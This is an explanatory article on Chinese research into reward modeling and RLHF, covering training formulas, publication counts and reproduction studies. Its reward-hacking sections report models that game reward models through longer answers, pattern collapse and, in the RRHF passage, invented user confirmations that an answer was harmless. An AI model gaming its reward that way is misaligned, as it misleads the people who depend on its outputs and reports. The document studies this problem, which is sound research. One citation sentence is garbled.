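# Chinese academic research on reward modeling and AI alignment

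## Reward models, preference learning and the institutions involved

Reward modeling is a method for training AI systems from human judgments. People compare answers, a model learns from the comparisons to score new answers, and another model then learns to produce answers that score well. The method is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers at American and British organizations developed the core techniques between 2017 and 2023. Chinese institutions have since come to produce a large amount of research on them, and on AI safety more widely. "Chinese" here refers to where an author works (a university, state-backed laboratory or company based in mainland China), not nationality or ancestry.

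Most of this work builds on one training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or tries to replace some part of it.

### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. This works well for a video game with a score, but badly for a task like scrambling an egg, where anyone can recognize success but nobody knows how to write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to learn the reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about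 an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was trained in a sequence of steps that later papers mostly take for granted.

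Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.

To create the preference data, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains several preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

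The pairs then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns differences in score into probabilities of winning. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. If r is the score, then

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

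and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is then 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the model instead scores the chosen answer one point below, the probability falls to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313. The loss is also steeper for the misordered pair (a slope of 0.73 against 0.27, ignoring sign), so that pair has almost three times as much influence on the training update.

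The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of the labelers who produced its training data 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. It does so under a restraint:

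maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The prompt is x, the answer is y, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities for answers have moved from those of π₀. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). With β at 0.05, an answer that is 100 times as likely under π as under π₀ loses 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers resembling those of π₀, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. It also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring replies.

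InstructGPT carried out this step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains the model in many small steps. It divides the probability of each choice under the updated model by its probability before the update, and clips that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good choice has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective in that update. On simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behavior gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with the same objective unclipped. PPO also trains a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that a choice gets credit only for reward above that estimate. RLHF with PPO therefore runs four networks at once: the model in training, its frozen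 copy, the reward model and the value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek later developed, does not use a value model.

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to "human values" in any broad sense.

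A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described similar work at Anthropic, but with two separate sets of comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful reply. The two goals conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on a mixture could handle both. Anthropic released the data, and academic groups in many countries, including China, trained their reward models on it. To address the conflict between the two goals, Peking University researchers later gave harmfulness a separate scoring model, called the cost model.

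### Preference learning without a reward model

Four networks are a lot to run, and reinforcement learning is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that some algebra removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the KL-penalized objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form:

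π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal model is the starting model with high-reward answers made more likely. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

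The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model and its frozen copy:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] )

This is the earlier loss with the reward replaced by a score computed from the model's own probabilities. If β is 0.5 and training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by 7.4, the gap between their scores is 1 and the loss is again 0.313.

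DPO did as well as or better than PPO-based RLHF in tests on summarization, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It needs two networks where PPO needs four and generates no new text during training, which makes it attractive to university groups with little computing power. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the answers the model comes to prefer during training are never scored. It also produces no standalone reward model to rank answers or filter data.

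Lambert (2025) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people now use "RLHF" for several overlapping approaches, including those derived from DPO. A paper with "RLHF" in its title may therefore not involve reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking

A reward model estimates what people want, and training searches for answers that it rates highly. Some of those answers will be good, but others will be rated highly because the estimate is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University in Shanghai, defines reward hacking as optimization that moves a model toward outputs that raise the measured reward but worsen performance on the true objective. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

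Bai and colleagues had already tested for overoptimization against a reward model. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two for reinforcement learning. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models gave the language model rising scores. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the one held back, and the extra reward came from quirks of that particular reward model.

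The most common bias in reward models is a preference for longer answers. In *Loose lips sink ships*, also from Fudan, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that longer answers tended to get higher scores. They then trained a model to write short summaries, with and without the KL penalty. The average summary length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the shorter summaries by 58% to 42%.

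*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study from three American institutions, examines how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from longer answers, using three datasets. On one of them, which consists of long answers to general questions, PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for standard PPO. On a dataset of technical questions, about half of the gain in reward was unrelated to length.

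The judges in those comparisons were language models, which may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length-only training did, yet it won only 48% of the time. Length is also partly a real signal of quality, since a longer answer can contain more information.

Part of the bias begins with people. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a paper from 2025, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025)

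 traces it to human raters, who favor longer outputs disproportionately. But Singhal and colleagues found their datasets only slightly tilted toward long answers, while the reward models trained on them tracked length closely. Training seems to magnify a small tilt, presumably because length is so much easier to detect than quality.

Shen and colleagues tried to correct the length bias by training two scorers together. The large one learned from the pairs in the normal way, while the small one was given deliberately garbled text, from which it could learn little except length. They then discarded the small scorer, along with the length signal it had captured, and used only the large one. In one test this cut the average answer length from 689 to 586, and human judges gave the new model a 57% win rate over ordinary PPO. The model had averaged 513 before reinforcement learning, so the method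 reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The problem remains when human labelers are replaced. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on an AI judge's preferences inherits that judge's blind spots. For verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer or runs tests. It does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound proof.

### Who publishes, and where

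Both Fudan papers are typical products of a Chinese university group. *Loose lips sink ships* has eight authors, including two co-first authors and two professors as corresponding authors. Its funding came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, and from Shanghai city programs. Three of its authors also worked on the 2026 survey, whose first authors are mostly new. Similar groups exist at Tsinghua and Peking universities in Beijing, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and elsewhere. Graduate students usually do the experiments and are listed first.

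The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national body, runs its own research institutes and trains graduate students. Newer state-backed laboratories are closer to industry. Shanghai AI Lab develops large models and runs a widely used platform for testing them, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does similar work with money from the city and the science ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, tests commercial models. Companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and ByteDance also publish research. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coordinating body, dates from February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

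These institutions share researchers and often run joint projects. A doctoral student may spend a year as an intern at a company or state laboratory and list both it and the university on the resulting paper. The newsletter AI Safety in China gives two examples of joint projects from research on OpenClaw, a software agent: a security framework from Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group, and the repair of a vulnerability by CAICT with Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities. Any count of papers by institution depends on how the counter credits papers with more than one affiliation.

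Career prospects affect what students choose to study. A Chinese safety researcher quoted by Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, says the field relies largely on people's own time and motivation, with no assurance that the work will help their careers.

Conferences, which peer-review submissions, carry more prestige in this field than journals. ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers language technology. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) cover machine learning in general. Most papers appear earlier on arXiv, a free online archive that screens submissions but does not peer-review them, so other groups have often built on a paper by the time a conference accepts it. Rafailov and colleagues posted DPO on arXiv in May 2023 and presented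 it at NeurIPS that December.

### The word *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" often suggests accidents and loss of control, while "AI security" suggests hackers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the Chinese term can cover extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content, and that some translators therefore write "safety/security". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the translation newsletter ChinAI, still uses "safety/security".

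Official Chinese standards define AI safety risks broadly. A 2024 standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, names more than 30, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. It also includes rules for answering questions about China's political system and history. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, the version that regulators issued in March 2025 lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

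Analysts disagree about how far the official meaning has moved. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese policy documents are beginning to include the extreme risks that worry researchers abroad. The China Media Project warns against inferring too much agreement from shared vocabulary, because the rules companies must follow still put political control first. Both views can be right, because a word this broad can gain a new meaning while keeping its old ones.

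It is hard to tell from the title what a Chinese paper on "large model safety" studies. It may test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, leaks private data, or repeats a banned political claim. It may also concern frontier safety, meaning severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. To tell these apart, readers have to look at the test questions and what the experiments measured.

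## How much Chinese institutions publish, 2017 to 2026

Estimates of China's share of AI research range from about an eighth to more than half, depending on how analysts define the field and divide credit for joint papers. The broadest counts include everything from robotics to speech recognition, while the narrowest cover a few dozen papers a month on frontier safety.

### All AI research

The broadest figures come from OpenAlex, a free database of more than 245 million research outputs. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. China first passed the US in the mid-2000s, but its share dropped from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015. In 2020 the two countries were still close, at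 20.6% and 18.5%, so most of the present gap opened while RLHF was spreading. The American share could fall even if American institutions published more papers every year, because output elsewhere could grow faster.

These percentages use fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper among its authors. Hung gives the example of a paper with four authors in the US, one in China and one in France, based on where their institutions are. The US gets 4/6 of a paper, and China and France get 1/6 each. Under full counting, the main alternative, each of the three countries gets one whole paper. Full counting favors countries that collaborate a lot, and its percentages can add up to more than 100.

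OpenAlex has institutional affiliations for only about 51% of AI papers, and Hung's shares cover only those papers. This distorts the shares if one country's records are more complete than another's. For example, if two countries each published 100 papers and the database had affiliations for 60 from the first and 40 from the second, their shares would be 60% and 40% instead of 50% each. The 2025 figure is also provisional, because papers from late in the year take time to enter the database.

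The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, has its own database and uses full counting. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 25% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had an author at a Chinese institution, and 18% had one at an American institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most of any institution, nearly 20,000 of about 1.2 million articles. But among highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the top 10% of each publication year, 36% had an author at an American institution and 31% had one at a Chinese institution.

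In Hung's later data, China also leads on citations. Of the 2025 AI papers from 11 countries and the European Union, China had about 38%, but it had about 48% of the high-impact ones. The US had 15% to 16% of the papers and 13% to 14% of the high-impact ones. Some of the difference from ETO's result may be real change since 2022. But Hung's threshold for high impact is also lower (the top quarter of papers, adjusted for age, instead of the top tenth), and the 2025 papers had had little time to be cited when Hung downloaded the data. Hung also cautions that citations depend partly on the size and habits of a country's research community. A country with many researchers has many people who might cite its papers.

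### AI safety research

ETO estimates that AI safety makes up about 2% of AI research. Chinese institutions are less prominent in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. In its Research Almanac, ETO counted 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024 (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with a Chinese author (12%). Every other country had far fewer. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period, while American output grew by 66%.

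The table gives ETO's figures for the seven largest producers. The "highly cited share" is the proportion of each country's articles that are highly cited.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 13.5% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10.2% | 32.3 |
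| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 12.7% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14.1% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19.4% | 50.9 |

ETO's definition of AI safety is very broad and, like *anquan*, covers both safety and security, along with related concerns. A machine learning model selects the articles and sometimes includes irrelevant ones, so ETO treats all of these numbers as estimates. The database also omits articles published only in Chinese, so the true Chinese total is higher. This omission probably matters little for reward modeling, because the most prestigious conferences publish in English.

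ETO's older figures can't be directly combined with these to show a trend. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, put the American share at 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition has fewer American articles, even though it covers a later period and the field is growing. Presumably ETO changed its classifier or its affiliation data between editions. The apparent drop in the American share, from 30% to 21%, may therefore have little to do with what American researchers published. China's share was 12% in both editions.

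### Highly cited papers and average citations

American and Chinese safety articles are about equally likely to be highly cited, although American articles average about a third more citations (48.1 against 35.5). Of the 11,829 American articles, 1,643 (13.9%) are highly cited, as are 916 of the 6,772 Chinese articles (13.5%). ETO's percentages imply about 5,500 highly cited articles out of about 56,000 worldwide, or roughly the top tenth. The rates were also similar in the older edition, where American institutions had 30% of all safety articles and 44% of the highly cited ones, and Chinese institutions had 12% and 18%. Each country's share of highly cited articles was therefore about one and a half times its share of all articles.

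Both facts can hold because an article that barely reaches the top tenth counts as much toward that share as one with thousands of citations, while an average includes every citation. American articles in the top tenth average 235.3 citations and Chinese ones 171.8. These articles contribute 32.7 citations to the overall American average (1,643 × 235.3 / 11,829) and 23.2 to the Chinese one (916 × 171.8 / 6,772). That difference accounts for three-quarters of the gap between the overall averages. The averages for all other articles are much closer, at about 17.9 for the United States and 14.2 for China.

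ETO ranks each article against others from the same year, but the citation averages combine older articles with newer ones, which have had less time to attract citations. If output grew at a steady rate in both countries, about 55% of the Chinese articles and about 40% of the American ones came from 2023 and 2024. The Chinese average would then be lower even if Chinese articles gained citations just as fast.

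Individual institutions show the same pattern. Tsinghua University has 145 highly cited safety articles, more than any other organization, and Carnegie Mellon University is second with 126. But Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 365.7 citations, while Tsinghua's average 162.9. Chinese groups write many well-cited safety papers but fewer of the most widely cited ones.

In ETO's figures for AI as a whole from 2017 to 2022, the American share was 18% of all articles and 36% of highly cited ones. The Chinese share was 25% of all articles and 31% of highly cited ones. Chinese institutions publish relatively little on safety, but their safety papers compare better with American work than Chinese AI papers in general did.

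### ACL

The ACL conference is closer to the subject of reward modeling than either of these databases, since its papers are about language. *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a post on CSPaper, an online forum about peer review, gives author shares by country. China's share of first authors rose from 30.5% in 2024 to 51.3% in 2025, while the US share fell from 29.5% to 14.0%. Among all of the roughly 20,000 authors in 2025, China had 51.0% and the US 18.6%. The US share is higher among all authors than among first authors, which suggests that people at American institutions often joined papers led from elsewhere.

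Such a large change in one year is suspicious. Submissions rose by 70% to 8,360, which implies about 4,900 the year before. If the shares describe submissions, the number with Chinese first authors rose from about 1,500 to 4,300, while the number with American first authors fell from about 1,450 to 1,170. These changes may be real, but a change of method could produce the same figures, for example if the shares were of submissions in one year and of accepted papers in the other. Joanne gives no method for either year.

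The chairs' opening messages in ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025) and *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) report submissions, reviewers and acceptance rates, but give no figures by country. Submissions rose another 45% in 2026, to 12,148. In both years, one of the four program chairs, who make the final decisions on papers, worked at a Chinese institution: Harbin Institute of Technology in 2025 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2026.

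The direction of the change is more believable than its speed. ETO found a slight American lead in language research between 2017 and 2022, so China must have overtaken the US since then if the 2025 figures are roughly right. China also accounts for nearly 36% of all AI papers, so it could plausibly have half the authors at a conference on language models.

### Frontier safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, keeps a much narrower list. For its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept only those about frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. A paper on protecting a small image classifier from tampering would not qualify, even if the same defense might work on a larger system.

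Concordia AI found an average of six such papers a month from about April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. Its latest edition came out in July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China* (2026). That edition has about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

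The figure of 15 is a six-month average, while the later two are single months. Researchers often finish papers just before a conference deadline, so a single month's count can be unusually high. But deadlines alone are unlikely to explain why the count nearly quadrupled in about two years.

Concordia AI's list is much smaller than ETO's. Its fifteen papers a month come to 180 a year, while ETO's count of Chinese safety articles reached about 2,100 in 2024, if it grew steadily. On these rough figures, fewer than one in ten Chinese papers that ETO classifies as AI safety would meet Concordia AI's definition of frontier safety. Estimates of how much Chinese institutions publish on AI safety can therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on what the term includes.

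Concordia AI also identifies the main research groups. In 2024 a group qualified if at least one member had been among the last two or three authors, usually the senior researchers, on three or more frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in October 2023, when the criteria were less strict. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. If the three-paper rule still applies, some of the increase in groups comes from existing researchers publishing more, since total output nearly quadrupled. EconoTimes adds that the figures don't measure funding for safety research or the number of full-time jobs it supports outside established institutions.

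### Which papers count as Chinese

Research can be hard to assign to a country when a company's researchers work outside its home country, as with two groups on Concordia AI's 2024 list. Microsoft Research Asia is an American company's laboratory in Beijing. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but researchers in the US did the safety work that put its team on the list. Classifying the groups by where the researchers work, instead of by company headquarters, would make Microsoft Research Asia Chinese and the ByteDance team American.

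Many researchers also train in China and then take jobs abroad. SimPO, a 2024 simplification of DPO, came from the University of Virginia and Princeton University, so it counts as American regardless of where its authors studied. Counting by institution is right for measuring what Chinese institutions produce, but would be wrong for studying where the field's researchers come from.

Counts also differ in whether they include Hong Kong. OpenAlex gives Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan their own country codes, so Hung's figures for China cover only the mainland. A count that includes Hong Kong's universities would be higher. Even fractional counting can misassign credit for researchers with posts in two countries, because the credit depends on how the database recorded their affiliations.

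Author names can't make up for missing affiliation data. Paper Copilot's *ACL 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists the most frequent authors but not their affiliations or countries. Yang Liu is listed with 20 papers, but several researchers in the field share that name, including a Microsoft employee on the conference's organizing committee. According to Paper Copilot, its country charts may have blank entries where affiliations are missing or ambiguous.

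### How to count reward modeling papers

None of these datasets has a category for reward modeling or preference learning, and no one seems to have published a count of Chinese research on either. Someone could compile one from the ACL and NeurIPS proceedings.

The papers are easy to collect. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of references to works that don't exist, collected 17,842 papers from the ACL Anthology, the free online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They came from six conferences over two years, including workshops. Papers usually list their authors' affiliations on the first page, which can fill in data missing from conference databases.

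The next step is to search titles and abstracts for terms such as "reward model", "preference optimization", "RLHF", "process reward" and "verifiable reward". Searching for "alignment" alone would return too many irrelevant papers, because in machine translation the term means matching words between two languages. "DPO" and "GRPO" would also return many papers that only use these methods to build something else, such as a medical chatbot, without contributing to the methods themselves. A sensible rule would include a paper only if it proposes, tests or explains a way to collect preferences, learn a reward or train on one.

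People then need to check samples of both the papers that match and the papers that don't. ACL accepted 3,091 papers in 2025, including those in Findings, its second tier. Suppose the search matches 300 of them and readers judge 80% of a sample to be relevant, which gives about 240 relevant papers. If 1% of a sample from the other 2,791 is also relevant, the search missed about 28, and the best estimate is 268. Without the second sample, the count would be too low by about a tenth.

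The rule for crediting papers by author affiliation should be fixed before counting begins. If a paper has five authors, with three at Fudan (including the first author), one at the University of Hong Kong and one at Princeton, fractional counting gives mainland China 0.6 of the paper and Hong Kong and the US 0.2 each. Full counting gives each of them one paper, and first-author counting gives the whole paper to mainland China. Reporting all three counts would show how much the result depends on the rule.

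A comparison across years would need to use reward modeling's share of each conference's papers. ACL accepted 4,459 papers in 2026, 44% more than the year before, so the number on reward modeling could rise sharply even if interest stayed flat. A conference count would also miss the technical reports that companies such as DeepSeek post on arXiv and never submit for review.

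## Reproducing RLHF and building open preference data, 2022 to early 2024

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had described the main steps of RLHF before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but other groups could not directly reproduce them because OpenAI had published neither its training code nor its reward models. Meta's LLaMA language models, which researchers could download from early 2023, gave them a starting point, and supervised fine-tuning of these models was fairly cheap. Many groups stopped there because PPO needed four networks in memory and was very sensitive to its settings, and failed runs wasted expensive computing time. Preference data was also scarce, and most public collections were small or covered a single task, such as summarization.

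Between April 2023 and January 2024, a group at Alibaba proposed an alternative to PPO, a group at Fudan looked for settings that would keep PPO stable and then cleaned up existing preference labels, and a group at Tsinghua used GPT-4 to produce new labels.

### Ranking answers without PPO

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to rank answers correctly. The paper came from Alibaba and Tsinghua, and Alibaba's research intern program funded the work.

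RRHF first collects several answers to each prompt. They can come from the model itself, another model or a person. Most of the experiments used six: four from the model, plus the preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic's public dataset. A reward model gives each answer a reward r. The language model then gives each answer a score p, its average log-probability per token:

p = (1 / number of tokens) · Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

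Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens. The loss has two parts:

ranking loss = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)), over all pairs of answers with different rewards

fine-tuning loss = −log π(best answer | prompt)

Training minimizes their sum. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and there are three answers (the numbers are invented):

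| Answer | Reward r | Model's score p |
|---|---|---|
| A: Blot it, then use cold water and a little dish soap. | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| B: Scrub it hard with hot water. | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| C: Red wine is made from dark grapes. | −0.8 | −1.5 |

The rewards rank the answers A, B, C, but the model gives B the highest score. The pair A and B therefore adds −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3 to the ranking loss. The other two pairs are already in the right order and add nothing. Training makes A more likely and B less likely until A scores higher, and the fine-tuning loss raises A's score further. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the result would be the same if A's reward were 140.

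RRHF needs no value model, and because it usually collects the answers before training begins, it needs no frozen copy of the starting model either. Training therefore keeps only one network in memory, or two with the reward model. RRHF adds only about 30 lines to ordinary fine-tuning code. DPO, which appeared a month later, compares only two answers at a time and still needs the frozen copy.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, RRHF and PPO both reached an average reward of −1.03, up from −1.18 before training. A different way of sampling answers raised RRHF's average to −0.96. These rewards came from the same reward model used in training, which matched human labels only 68% of the time, so human comparisons of the answers are better evidence. People preferred RRHF's answer 27% of the time and PPO's 25%, and called the rest ties.

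RRHF is limited by the answers it trains on. The trained model's average reward was usually close to that of the best answers in its training set, and rarely much higher. When Yuan and colleagues trained three different starting models using only the two answers to each prompt in Anthropic's dataset, all three ended with an average reward of −1.31.

They also tried collecting new answers during training, as PPO does. The average reward rose to 0.34, but the model wrote friendly, meaningless replies full of thanks. In some runs it also generated a question about whether its answer was harmless and helpful, followed by a made-up user reply confirming that it was. Adding a KL penalty mostly solved the problem and gave a higher reward (−0.86) than either PPO or standard RRHF, but it required the frozen copy of the model that RRHF was supposed to avoid.

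### Which PPO settings prevent collapse

Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan, working with ByteDance, kept PPO and tried to find out why it failed. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), they hired annotators to label 39,000 Chinese preference pairs, trained a reward model on them and ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model under many settings.

With plain PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss looked healthy, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The model had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse, a form of reward hacking. The useful warning signs were longer answers, increasing drift from the starting model, and falling perplexity, which meant that the model had become very sure of what to write next.

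The table shows what happened when they changed individual settings.

| Setting | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running measure of their spread | No clear benefit |
| Reward normalization and clipping | Centers rewards on their average and cuts off extremes | More stable, but some settings still drifted toward collapse |
| Clipping the probability ratio | Limits each update, as in the original PPO paper | Little effect at any limit tested |
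| KL penalty on each token | Charges the model for moving away from its starting point | Lasting stability |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the model for keeping its options open | Could work, but a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
| No supervised fine-tuning first | Starts PPO from the raw language model | Severe loss of language ability |
| Training the value model first | Gives PPO better estimates of expected reward from the start | More stable training |

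The result for ratio clipping is surprising because clipping made a large difference in the robot tasks of the original PPO paper. One possible reason is that those tasks used true scores, not a reward model's estimates. Clipping limits the size of each step, but many small steps toward outputs that a flawed reward model scores too highly still end in collapse. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total from the model it started as.

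The group combined the settings that worked into a recipe called PPO-max. It first normalizes and clips the reward:

adjusted reward = clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

If past rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, an answer with a reward of 9 is four standard deviations above average. With the cap δ set to 0.3, one of the values tested, it counts as 0.3, so the model gains nothing from scoring above 1.6. PPO-max then subtracts the KL penalty. It starts the value model as a copy of the reward model and trains it before PPO begins. It also clips the value model's loss and the overall size of each update, trains only on recently generated answers, and mixes in ordinary text so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. With these methods, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

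On English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, people preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model it started from 5% of the time. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. ChatGPT was still better, but when GPT-4 judged answers to the harmful prompts, PPO-max cut the share of losses to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues released their code and reward models, but cautioned that they had aimed for stability, which doesn't guarantee better answers.

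They also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in PPO. Their model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

### Mislabeled preferences

In the follow-up, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Fudan and the surveillance-equipment company Hikvision tried to find doubtful labels in Anthropic's dataset without having people relabel the data. The dataset was bound to contain many such labels, because Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

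They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair, they took the gap

d = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

from every model and averaged the ten gaps. A large positive average means that the models strongly agree with the human label. An average near zero means that they see little difference, and a negative one means that they prefer the answer the human rejected. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average, even though the models had been trained on those very labels.

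The average gap was 9.16 when a user asked for a singer's home address and the human had chosen a refusal over an answer that gave an address. It was 0.0027 when another user asked for help with a running routine and both answers just asked what kind the user wanted. For a question about studying for a test, it was −5.86.

The spread among the ten models was largest for pairs at both ends of the scale, the apparent errors and the very strong preferences, so a large spread doesn't identify bad labels by itself.

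To test the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs. Its labels matched the human ones for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of those with averages near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. They also trained new reward models, each on a different tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing.

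The simplest repair is to flip the labels of the suspicious pairs. A more cautious one, label smoothing, treats a label as probably right:

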